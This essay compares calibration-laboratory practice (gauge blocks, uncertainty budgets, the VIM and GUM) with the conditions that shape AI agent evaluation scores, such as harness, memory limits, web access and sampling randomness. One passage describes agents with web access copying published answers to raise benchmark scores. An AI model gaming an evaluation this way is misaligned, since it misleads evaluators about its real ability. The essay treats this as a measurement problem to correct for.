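# Stating the conditions under which an AI agent evaluation is valid, and what calibration laboratories can teach about it

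## Calibration certificates and agent evaluations

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system uses tools over many steps to complete tasks, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks completed. That number depends on the AI model, but also on the software that runs the model, the machine it works on, the time it gets and the grader's rules. Calibration laboratories, which check thermometers, weights and gauges against references, have dealt with the same kind of dependence for over a century. They record the conditions, estimate the uncertainty and print both next to the result.

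### Calibrating a gauge block

A gauge block is a small steel block with two very flat, parallel faces a known distance apart. Machine shops use these blocks to set and check their measuring tools, so the blocks need checking too. EA (2022), the European association of accreditation bodies, works through an example in its guide to measurement uncertainty. The laboratory takes the customer's 50 mm block and a reference block of the same nominal length and material, whose length is given on its own certificate. It stands the blocks upright in a comparator, an instrument that touches the upper and lower faces, and reads the difference in length. Five readings give differences of −100, −95, −80, −95 and −100 nanometres, so on average the customer's block is 94 nm shorter than the reference. The reference is 50.000 02 mm long, so the customer's block is 49.999 926 mm long.

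Steel expands as it warms, so a length without a temperature means little at this scale. By convention, length measurements refer to 20 °C. By EA's figure for the expansion of steel, the same block would be about 1,700 nm longer at 23 °C, far more than the 94 nm the laboratory wants to measure. The staff let both blocks settle to room temperature before they start. They estimate that the blocks end up within 0.05 °C of each other and within 0.5 °C of 20 °C, and they include the remaining doubt about temperature in the measurement uncertainty.

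A certificate for this block would identify the item (a grade 0 block, nominal length 50 mm), the method (comparison with a reference block) and the conditions (a reference temperature of 20 °C). It would give the result as 49.999 926 mm ± 69 nm, with a note that the interval has a coverage probability of about 95%. It would also name the reference, which has its own uncertainty of ± 30 nm. The formal rules for certificates require more, but these are the parts that matter for a comparison with AI.

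EA's case is a textbook example with tidy numbers, but working procedures are much the same. In North Carolina Standards Laboratory's *Calibration of Liquid-in-Glass and Digital Thermometers* (2021), staff put the customer's thermometer in a temperature-controlled bath beside a standard thermometer, in a room between 18 and 23 °C, and the difference between the two readings becomes the correction. They also put in a third thermometer, the check standard, whose normal behaviour is on record. If it gives an odd reading, the staff know something is wrong with the set-up and look for the cause before trusting the calibration.

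### Scoring a coding agent

The following case is invented, but each part of it is ordinary. An evaluator has 200 tasks for testing how well Model M repairs software. One of them is a bug report about a calendar program that shows the wrong hour for cities with half-hour time zones.

Model M is a language model, which by itself only takes in text and puts out text. To turn it into an agent, the evaluator needs a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it prompts, context and tools. The harness sends Model M the bug report, some general instructions and a description of two tools (a command line and a file editor). Model M replies with a request to list the files. The harness carries out the request, sends back the output (cutting anything over 10,000 characters) and waits for the next request.

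The commands run in an environment, which here is a fresh virtual machine with 4 GB of memory, a copy of the calendar program, a specific version of Python, and a network connection that reaches only a package server. At step 14 the agent runs the program's own tests. They need more than 4 GB, so the operating system kills them, and the agent carries on without knowing the results. At step 20 it requests a newer time-zone library from the package server and gets whichever version the server has that day. At step 41 it declares the job done, within the limit of 60 steps. With a limit of 40, this trial (one attempt by the agent at one task) would have been a failure.

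The grader, in this case a script, then copies the changed files to a clean machine and runs twelve tests that the agent never saw. All twelve pass, so the trial counts as a success. The evaluator runs the other 199 tasks the same way and counts 123 successes out of 200, or 61.5%.

A bare leaderboard row for this work would read "Model M, 61.5%". Set against the gauge block's certificate, it looks like this:

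| On the gauge block's certificate | Counterpart in the coding evaluation | What the leaderboard row has |
|---|---|---|
| Item: grade 0 block, nominal 50 mm | Model version and settings, perhaps the harness as well | Model name |
| Method: comparison with a reference block | Tasks, harness, tools, budget, grader | Name of the benchmark, at the top of the page |
| Conditions: 20 °C | Memory, software versions, network, contents of the package server | Nothing |
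| Result: 49.999 926 mm | 123 of 200 tasks | 61.5% |
| Uncertainty: ± 69 nm, about 95% | Variation between trials, choice of tasks, grader mistakes, effects of the environment | Nothing |
| Reference: a block with its own certificate | No counterpart | Nothing |

Some leaderboards also print details such as the name of the harness or an error bar. But the row omits the steps at which the memory ran out and the package server mattered, so a reader who sees a rival model at 64% can't tell whether it is better at repairing software or had 8 GB of memory.

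### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has an official dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, made up of eight international organisations, publishes it; the third edition is JCGM (2012). A companion document, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), explains how to calculate and state an uncertainty.

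The *measurand* is the quantity that somebody intends to measure, and its definition includes the state of the thing being measured. In one of JCGM's examples, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so a reading taken at 23 °C needs a correction before it can be used as a value for it. According to *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the third edition, analysts have to think clearly about what they intend to measure and state it at the beginning of whatever they publish. For the example above, "coding ability" would be a poor measurand. "The share of these 200 tasks that Model M completes in this harness, with 60 steps and 4 GB of memory" is clumsy but much better. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from a loose definition *definitional uncertainty*, and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement, however careful.

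An *influence quantity* is something other than the measurand that affects the result. The 2012 VIM limits the term to things that disturb the measuring instrument. The temperature of a micrometer therefore qualifies, but the temperature of the rod it measures does not, because that can be part of the measurand's definition. The GUM uses the term for both. Its broader sense suits agents better, since it is often hard to say where the instrument stops and the item begins. In that sense, the memory limit and the state of the package server are influence quantities unless the evaluator includes them in the measurand's definition.

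*Error* and *uncertainty* are different things. Error is the measured value minus a reference value. If the standard thermometer reads 25.00 °C and the customer's reads 25.12 °C, the error is 0.12 °C, and the laboratory can correct for it. Outside the calibration laboratory, there is usually no reference value. As Piano (2026) explains in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, the true value is generally unknown, so the error is unknown too, and uncertainty describes how large it might be. If the coding evaluator's script rejects a correct repair because of a bug in one of the hidden tests, that is an error, and the evaluator may never find out about it. The uncertainty is the allowance the evaluator makes for such faults.

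Repeating a measurement and averaging the results reduces random errors, but not a bias that affects every reading in the same way, as Piano points out. In the gauge block example, the scatter of the five readings contributes only 5.4 nm to the uncertainty, while imperfections in the comparator contribute 18.5 nm and the possible temperature difference between the blocks contributes 16.6 nm. A laboratory that counted only the scatter would state an uncertainty of ± 11 nm, whereas EA's full calculation gives ± 69 nm.

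Those last figures are *expanded uncertainties*. The *standard uncertainty* is the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. For the gauge block, it is 34.3 nm after all the contributions are combined by the GUM's rules. The laboratory multiplies this by a coverage factor, here 2, to get the expanded uncertainty, which gives an interval with a coverage probability of roughly 95%. The factor has to be on the certificate, or the reader may mistake two standard deviations for one. An agent's score needs a stated coverage factor for the same reason. For 123 successes in 200 tasks, the textbook formula for a proportion gives a standard uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points and an expanded one of about 6.9, so the same 61.5% could be reported with either "± 3.4" or "± 6.9". That formula covers only chance in the choice of tasks and in the trials, which corresponds to the scatter in the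 five readings. It does not account for the memory limit or the faulty hidden test.

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same people repeat a measurement on the same or similar objects with the same procedure and equipment, under the same conditions, in the same place and within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when the place, the people and the equipment differ. The difference between two scores is a matter of repeatability if the evaluator reruns the 200 tasks the same afternoon, and of reproducibility if a second organisation runs them on its own machines. Software engineers often call a result reproducible when the same code gives the same output again, which is closer to what metrologists mean by repeatable. *Intermediate precision* applies to repeats in one place over a longer period during which some things change. This includes testing a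 model through a company's online service over several months, whether or not the tester knows what has changed. For both intermediate precision and reproducibility, JCGM says a specification should list what changed and what stayed the same, as far as is practical.

Metrologists still dispute this vocabulary. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January session, records a decision to put a fourth edition of the VIM to a six-month vote. The committee's two working groups had failed to agree on what "measurement uncertainty" means. One proposal was to replace the mathematical definition with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 of some 900 participants in a webinar gave an opinion. Two thirds of those liked the new wording, though half also wanted more justification for it. The draft keeps the old definition. It also covers nominal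 properties, such as blood group or colour, which put a thing in a category and have no size, more fully than the third edition does. The fuller coverage could be the more useful change for AI evaluators, because the verdict on a single trial, pass or fail, is also a category.

### Calibration and testing

Calibration compares an instrument with a reference. In JCGM's definition, the laboratory first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the reference values, then uses that relation to turn a reading into a measurement result. The purpose is to support later measurements. For example, a thermometer's owner receives a correction from the laboratory and applies it to readings from then on.

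Testing determines a characteristic of an item by a set procedure, such as the load at which a rope breaks or whether a helmet survives a drop. The rope is not then used to measure other things, as a calibrated instrument is. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, covers both testing and calibration. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DGuide 99* lists it among the documents that refer to the VIM.

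An agent evaluation is much closer to testing. The evaluator wants to learn something about the agent, and the customer receives a score. This limits the comparison with calibration, most obviously in the last line of the table. The gauge block's length is the reference block's known length plus a small difference. Without that known length, the laboratory would know only that one block is 94 nm shorter than the other, not how long either is. Software repair has no agent with an agreed success rate to serve as a reference, and the score comes from counting successes.

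JCGM treats numbers of entities as proper quantities, with the number one as their unit. In an agent evaluation, though, the tasks, the budget and the grader determine what there is to count, so the score is better compared to hardness than to length. A Rockwell hardness test presses a point into a metal's surface under a set load and measures how deep it goes. JCGM gives Rockwell C hardness as an example of an ordinal quantity, which is related to other quantities only by empirical relations. With a different point or load, the number belongs to a different scale. Engineers still find hardness numbers useful, but they always say which scale they used. An agent's score seems to need its conditions stated at least as fully, and probably more so, because an agent evaluation has far more settings than a hardness test.

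With ropes and gauge blocks, it is easy to tell the item under test from the measuring equipment. In the coding example, the harness could be part of either. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. If the item under test is the model, the harness is part of the measuring equipment, and its cutting of long outputs is a disturbance. If the item is the complete system that a customer would buy, the cutting is one of the item's characteristics. The score is 61.5% in both cases, but it describes the model in the first and the whole system in the second.

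### Calls for a measurement science of AI

Several public bodies now want AI evaluators to learn from metrology. In the United States the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's measurement institute. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy on a set of maths problems. They add that some results come without error bars and that reports often lack details readers need to judge them. They list open questions, including how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate the sources of uncertainty in a set-up.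 Calibration laboratories do this with an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of uncertainty and its size.

Song and colleagues similarly find that current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Their statement came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. They add that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, a developer might promise to take extra precautions once a model scores 70% on a test of dangerous skills. If the score is uncertain by 7 points, the developer has to act at 63% or accept a fair chance of passing the threshold without knowing it. If the uncertainty is 2 points, it could wait until 68%.

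Metrologists have shown cautious interest in AI. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, argues that institutes like itself should help to test AI systems and quantify the uncertainty of their outputs. Because the paper promotes its publisher's own services, its admissions are perhaps the most informative part. It concedes that the thoroughness of metrology makes rapid work difficult, that such institutes have far less money and far fewer staff than large technology companies, and that the continuing assessment of AI algorithms against standards is probably a job for others. The working group behind the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According to JCGM's minutes, one of its main conclusions was that metrology and AI need a shared terminology, which suggests that work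 between the two fields is at an early stage.

Some objections to the whole programme come from inside metrology. In *Reality Check*, a position paper with five co-authors from the National Physical Laboratory, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) agree that metrology supplies the methods for judging any measurement result. But they think the biggest weakness of AI benchmarks is probably that they ignore how people use AI and act on its output. Stating the conditions better would not fix that. Even if an evaluator reported Model M's 61.5% with every setting and a flawless uncertainty estimate, a company with a different sort of code would still have to guess how well the agent would serve its programmers. This objection seems right, since metrology can clarify what a score refers to but can't establish whether that was worth measuring.

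The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is the most visible sign of official interest. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tells them to define what they are measuring before they start, and to check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. In the coding example, that check is about the closest equivalent to calibration, and the human judgements serve as the reference block.

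The guide covers tests in which a model answers questions, however, and excludes agent evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that much of the guide's advice applies to agent evaluations too, but that they raise additional problems, including how reliable the agent is and how the evaluator designs the harness and configures the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent works. The guide refers readers to other documents for those problems, including NIST's AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

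## Deciding which conditions define the score

Before a laboratory measures anything, somebody has to define the quantity in enough detail for the accuracy required. The GUM's example is a steel bar about one metre long. If the customer wants its length to the nearest micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), the definition has to include a temperature and an air pressure, and perhaps the way the bar rests on its supports. If the customer needs only the nearest millimetre, "the length of the bar" is enough, because a steel bar of that size grows by roughly 0.01 mm per degree and would have to warm by nearly 90 °C to gain a millimetre.

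The conditions for national standards are among the most carefully stated. *Description of United Kingdom primary standard of the metre* (1991) specifies that the metre bar must be at 0 °C and 1,013.250 millibars, lying on two rollers at least a centimetre thick and 571 mm apart. The rollers matter because a long bar bends slightly under its own weight.

Even this definition is incomplete, since a complete one would need an infinite amount of information. The missing details create definitional uncertainty, and JCGM notes that any change in the definition's detail changes that uncertainty. The GUM gives the example of measuring the thickness of a sheet of material with a micrometer. If the definition doesn't specify where to measure, each spot gives a slightly different thickness, and all of them are correct. Somebody has to measure in several places to find out how large the definitional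 uncertainty is, because repeated measurements at one spot would never reveal it.

The same thing happens if the evaluator of Model M defines the score as "the share of the 200 repair tasks that Model M completes". Suppose the model scores 61.5% on machines with 4 GB of memory and 65% on machines with 8 GB. Both figures fit the definition, so two evaluators could publish them and neither would be wrong. The definition should therefore include the memory limit if the score will be compared with the rival's 64%, because the limit determines which model scores higher. Someone who only wants to know whether Model M can complete a third of the tasks can ignore it.

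### Fix, correct or count

An evaluator can do three things with a condition: fix it as part of the definition, correct for its known effect, or let it vary and count the variation as uncertainty. Length measurement uses all three together. According to *Uncertainty and Dimensional Calibrations*, NIST reports every length at 20 °C, which fixes the temperature. The block on the bench may be slightly warmer or cooler, so the staff add a correction:

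ΔL = α (20 °C − t) L

Here L is the block's length, t its temperature and α its coefficient of thermal expansion, the fraction by which it grows per degree. The staff know neither t nor α perfectly, so they count the doubt that remains in the correction, where u stands for a standard uncertainty:

u²(ΔL) = [α L u(t)]² + [L (20 °C − t) u(α)]²

The second term grows as the block gets further from 20 °C. If u(α) is half a millionth per degree, the term contributes 2.5 nm for a 50 mm block at 20.1 °C. At 23 °C it contributes 75 nm, more than twice the entire standard uncertainty in EA's gauge block example. A correction works best when it follows a well-known law and is small. To keep this one small, *Calibration of Long Gauge Blocks* (1999), the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) protocol for a comparison between national laboratories, requires participants to measure close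 enough to 20 °C that uncertainty in the expansion coefficient doesn't dominate.

The effect of a memory limit doesn't follow a general formula, as the expansion of steel does. Steel expands smoothly, and by nearly the same amount per degree in every block, but a test suite that needs 5 GB fails at 4 GB and runs at 6 GB. An agent that runs its tests one file at a time may never reach the limit. To correct for memory, the evaluator would have to measure the effect separately for each model and set of tasks, and could run the evaluation at the customer's limit for about the same money. Fixing the limit is easier. The evaluator writes "4 GB" into the definition, and the killed test run in the calendar repair becomes part of what the score measures. To count the limit as uncertainty instead, the evaluator could give each trial a machine with between 4 and 16 GB, chosen at random from the sizes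 that customers use. The average would then describe the whole range, and the spread between small and large machines would go into the uncertainty for any one customer.

"Web access: on" defines very little, because pages and search results change from day to day. To hold web access constant, the evaluator can close the network or supply a saved copy of selected pages. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) took a lighter measure in *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle-physics calculations. For agents running in Claude Code, a commercial harness, they switched off the two web tools so that the agents couldn't use them to look up existing solutions. An agent with a command line can often download pages without such tools, so a strict definition has to cover the network connection as well.

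If the agent keeps web access, the evaluator can correct the score by reading the transcripts and marking as failed any trial in which the agent copied a published answer. This may overcorrect, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. The evaluator can measure the effect of ordinary drift in search results by running the tasks on different days. These repeat runs don't reveal the effect of leaked answers, which raise the score every day.

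Fixing the harness means naming its version and settings. Correcting for it would make sense only if each harness helped every model by about the same amount, and results for a closely related condition, the agent's tools, suggest otherwise. Menzo and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 eight tasks in symbolic physics, with ten trials per task. It succeeded in 8% of trials with the harness's built-in tools and in 79% with added tools for symbolic calculation. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every trial with the built-in tools alone, so the added tools could not have raised its score, and no single correction for their effect would fit both models.

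That leaves counting, where the evaluator runs the model in several harnesses and treats the spread in scores like the variation in thickness across the sheet. The sampling is weaker here, because anyone can pick spots on a sheet at random, but the three harnesses that an evaluator happens to have installed aren't a random sample. In practice, most conditions in an agent evaluation have to be either fixed or counted. Fixing a condition gives a more precise score than counting it, but the score applies to fewer situations.

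### Reference, rated and limiting conditions

Makers of measuring instruments also have to state the conditions under which their products work, and the VIM (JCGM) has three terms for such conditions. A *reference operating condition* is one prescribed for checking an instrument's performance or comparing results. The equivalent for agents would be a standard set-up for comparing scores, such as 8 GB of memory, a package server frozen on 1 October, a named harness version and 60 steps. The values would not have to be ideal, as long as everyone used them. *20 °C* (Doiron, 2007) recounts how industry used various reference temperatures for length until the International Committee for Weights and Measures unanimously adopted 20 °C in 1931, after 20 years of discussion and negotiation.

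JCGM defines a *rated operating condition* as one that must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022), from the vocabulary of legal metrology, is more concrete and describes a range of influence quantities within which stated properties of the instrument should stay inside given limits. An evaluator might write that with 6 to 16 GB of memory, and a package server that answers within two seconds, the score stays within 2 points of its value at the reference set-up. This would probably help readers more than a single exact setting, because few of them have the same machine as the evaluator. It also takes more work, since the evaluator has to run trials near both ends of the range and at some points in between.

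JCGM's *limiting operating condition* is an extreme that an instrument must withstand without damage, so that it still works properly once conditions return to the rated range. In an agent evaluation, the agent itself may create the extreme, for example by filling the disk or starting thousands of processes. That trial may be lost, but the next one should run normally. Using a fresh virtual machine for each trial keeps damage to the machine from carrying over, but it doesn't protect what the trials share, such as the package server or the evaluator's account with the model provider. One runaway agent could use up the account's request allowance and cause other trials to fail.

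### The model, the harness and the product

People use "Model M's score" for at least three measurands. Menzo and colleagues treat each trial as a random draw that depends on the complete configuration C, so the expected score is E[S | C], the average of the score S over many trials in that configuration. If C includes Model M and one particular harness, this is the score of *the model in this harness*, which is the easiest of the three to define.

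A score for *the model* has to deal with the other harnesses somehow. The evaluator could average over a set of harnesses or take the best result, and the two can disagree. In this invented example, Model N is the rival from the leaderboard:

| | Harness A | Harness B | Harness C | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 61.5% | 55% | 66% | 60.8% | 66% |
| Model N | 64% | 63% | 62% | 63% | 64% |

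Model N is ahead in harness A and on average, but Model M has the higher best score. The first column is more relevant to a company that already uses harness A, and the last column to one that is free to choose its harness.

*The product as deployed* is the third measurand, and the vendor chooses most of its conditions. Menzo and colleagues point out that a subscription application may set the model version, built-in instructions, context handling and core tools together, so an evaluator can't vary one while holding the others fixed. Even access to a bare model goes through a provider. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows less context or stores the model's numbers at lower precision. It asks evaluators to record the provider and whether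 the model's safeguards were on. A product's definition also needs a date, since the vendor may change any of these conditions later.

### HEPTABench's six factors

HEPTABench offers a workable way to sort all these conditions. It has six experimental factors, which the evaluator can change separately. The middle column below follows Menzo and colleagues, and the right column applies their scheme to the calendar repair.

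| Factor | What it covers | In the calendar repair |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Objective, correct answer, grading rules | Fix the time-zone bug; twelve hidden tests |
| Scaffolding | Material the agent gets at the start | Bug report, instructions, copy of the program |
| Model | Version, reasoning and sampling settings | Model M |
| Harness | The loop, context handling, built-in operations | Command line, file editor, cutting of long outputs |
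| Tools and skills | Specialist abilities added to the built-in ones | None |
| Provider | Service that runs the model | The developer's online service |

In HEPTABench, "scaffolding" means only the material for a particular task, though elsewhere it is often another word for the harness. In one physics task, the agent has to work out which versions of a hypothetical particle would produce at least three visible decays in a distant detector. In one variant it starts from the theory and the experimental inputs. In another it also receives the rates and energies at which the particle forms, and in the variant with the most scaffolding it also gets a ready-made simulation of the parent particles. All the variants ask for the same result and use the same grading rules, but a score on the last one covers only the later stages of the calculation. A reader could not tell from the benchmark's name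 alone which variant was used.

Memory and cost limits, the execution environment, interventions by the evaluator and the status of the infrastructure are *recorded controls*, which become part of the experimental design only when somebody deliberately varies them. HEPTABench also stores the configuration the evaluator requested and, where the provider reveals it, the one that ran, because a model name can point to a different version later.

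The scheme has some weaknesses. A skill may contain both instructions and operations that the agent can call, so adding one can change the scaffolding and the tools at the same time. Each harness also has its own built-in operations, so "built-in tools only" was a somewhat different condition in each of the four coding systems that Menzo and colleagues compared. And if the controls record that the machine had 4 GB, an evaluator would still need to run more trials to find out whether the score would hold at 8 GB. Still, an evaluator who filled in the six factors and the controls for Model M would have written most of a definition.

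### Identical settings or the best settings

Giving several models the same prompt, harness and limits can still favour one model over another. Calibration laboratories face a similar problem when they compare gauge blocks. *Uncertainty and Dimensional Calibrations* notes that two blocks of the same material need the same correction, whatever the temperature, so they can be compared safely even in a warm room. Blocks of different materials need different corrections, and a pair that matches in length at 20 °C won't match at 23 °C. Two AI models are more like blocks of different materials. A prompt written for Model N may suit Model M badly, in which case the difference in their scores is partly due to the prompt.

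The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates generating outputs from grading them. The grading should always be the same for every model, but whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of learns little from a prompt that works poorly for that model, and should look for a better one. The network calls this *capability elicitation*. It is clearly the right approach for testing dangerous skills, because a determined user would look for good settings too.

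If an evaluator elicits performance by trying twenty prompts on the same tasks and reports the highest score, some of that score is luck. The network therefore recommends separate sets of tasks: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning the settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Splitting the 200 repair tasks this way would leave perhaps 50 for the final score. At a success rate of 61.5%, the textbook formula gives an expanded uncertainty of about 14 points for 50 tasks, twice the figure for all 200. An evaluator with a small benchmark might do better to tune on tasks from outside it.

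"Best settings" is also an incomplete definition, because an evaluator can only find the best of the settings they try. Comparing Model M after two days of prompt-writing with Model N after two weeks would be unfair, even if each model ended up with a prompt that suited it. The definition should therefore include the search effort, such as the number of prompts tried and the hours or money spent. An evaluator who can afford it could publish a score at common settings next to the optimised one. A large gap between the two would show buyers that the model needs careful setup.

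### The objection from psychometrics

Some researchers would say that all this precision addresses the wrong problem. Length is a physical quantity, but coding ability is what psychologists call a *construct*, something that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour, like intelligence or extraversion. On this view, AI evaluators should learn from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, where the main question is *construct validity*, or whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

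Physical measurement rests on rules such as the additivity of length (two 50 mm blocks end to end make 100 mm). Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is far from clear that anything similar holds for capability, robustness or alignment, which overlap and lack settled definitions. Competence in one domain may also fail to carry over to another. Perrier suggests that metrology suits the hardware under an AI system, while tests of behaviour such as scheming may have more in common with psychometrics, and wants a theory that draws on both. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications and list problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws of current practice. Because they deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, their review is better evidence that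 the complaint is common than that most benchmarks deserve it.

The complaint could apply to Model M. Suppose the 200 bugs come from well-known programs and the model saw many of the repairs during training. The evaluator could hold the memory, network and harness perfectly constant and still be measuring recall. A psychometrician would be more likely to notice, by checking whether the scores agree with other programming tests and predict how the agent does at real work.

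Metrologists have a related dispute about whether nominal properties can be measured. The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* reserves "measurement" for quantities and uses "examination" for categories. The draft fourth edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps this distinction and adds 20 entries in a separate chapter, including "examinand" (the counterpart of measurand) and "examination uncertainty". In a comment on the draft, posted by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), ISO asked the working group to drop the chapter and call it all measurement. The group refused, saying this would contradict a century-long tradition.

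Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose expressing uncertainty about a category as a probability for each possible answer. A grader's verdict on a trial might then read "pass, 95%; fail, 5%". They also describe several formulas that reduce these probabilities to one number between 0 and 1. For this verdict, normalised entropy is 0.29 and Wilcox's variation ratio is 0.10, so a reader would need to know which formula the evaluator had used. Metrologists haven't agreed on a single formula. Work like this could help evaluators report doubtful verdicts, but it doesn't answer the psychometric objection, because a grader can be certain that a trial passed even when the task was a poor test of coding ability.

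The VIM's treatment of ordinal quantities answers this better. The third edition lists "subjective level of abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five" as an example, alongside Rockwell hardness, and the draft fourth edition still counts ordinal properties as quantities. Nobody can see another person's pain or calibrate it against a reference, but a doctor can record which question the patient answered, on what scale, and how long after taking a painkiller. The number would be much less useful without those details.

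Likewise, two evaluators may disagree about whether repairing bugs shows coding ability and still agree that Model M completed 123 of 200 tasks with 4 GB of memory and 60 steps. Psychologists also work this way, giving standardised tests with set instructions and a time limit. Stating the conditions also helps people investigate validity. If Model M's score turns out to be a poor guide to its performance at a software company, the tasks may be unrepresentative, or the memory limit may have killed test runs that the agent would have relied on at work. Someone who doesn't know the limit can't tell which explanation is right.

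The objection still partly applies to choosing the conditions. Working programmers look things up all day, so an evaluator who thinks of coding ability as getting programming work done has a good reason to allow web access, while one who thinks of it as skill without outside help has an equally good reason to block it. Metrology gives both of them a reason to state their choice, but they need a theory of coding ability to make it.

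## How much test conditions change agent scores

The memory limit in the calendar repair is fictional, but similar limits can change real scores by several points. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment in which its engineers varied the memory and processor capacity available to an agent and held everything else constant. Laboratories do the same to measure how far temperature shifts a reading. Other researchers have measured the effects of the harness, the token budget and repeating the same test, though many of their figures come from a single run of each configuration.

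### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic began the work in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure faults, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, but evaluators can enforce the recommendation strictly or loosely. Each trial runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The evaluator reserves some memory for the container and sets a limit at which the system kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial that would otherwise have succeeded. The hosting service behind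 the leaderboard followed the same published specification but tolerated short spikes.

The engineers then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources (1×) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1× to 2.1% at 3× and 0.5% with no cap. Between 1× and 3×, scores stayed within the noise (p = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time). With no cap, the score was 6 percentage points higher than at 1×, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

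Up to 3×, the extra memory mostly prevented infrastructure errors in trials that would have failed anyway, because the agent had hit the limit while exploring and wasn't close to a solution. Above 3×, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every trial that avoided an error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest seems to come from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

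In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

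So the memory limit is a disturbance that the evaluator should remove below 3×, but above that it helps define what the score measures. Anthropic recommends stating both the reserved amount and the kill limit for every task, and setting them so that scores at either end agree within the noise. This is close to what metrologists call a rated operating condition. However, the experiment's failure to detect a difference between 1× and 3× (p = 0.40) does not show that the difference is small. Scores in that range still varied by nearly 2 points, enough to decide which of two close models ranks higher.

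The 3× figure comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and may not hold elsewhere. The engineers also varied memory on SWE-bench, whose tasks are bug reports from real software projects. Across 227 problems with 10 samples each, raising memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. A smaller effect would be expected, since those tasks need less memory. Other Claude models showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes, and the company has not rigorously tested competitors' models.

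Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model slows down when traffic is heavy. They call this anecdotal and did not measure it.

### Repeating an unchanged test

Whether a difference of 2 or 6 points is large depends on how much scores vary between runs under the same conditions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The study ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is). Each of the twelve configurations ran all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 trials in total. The gap between the lowest and highest run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

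Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as before, even though a model at that setting should always pick the most likely next word and repeat itself exactly. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they split up the work and which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. The agent may then open a different file or try a different fix. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few per cent of their text.

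Temperature alone also affected one model's results. DeepSWE-preview completed 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in one harness, and 34.4% and 19.2% in the other. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, a difference within the noise.

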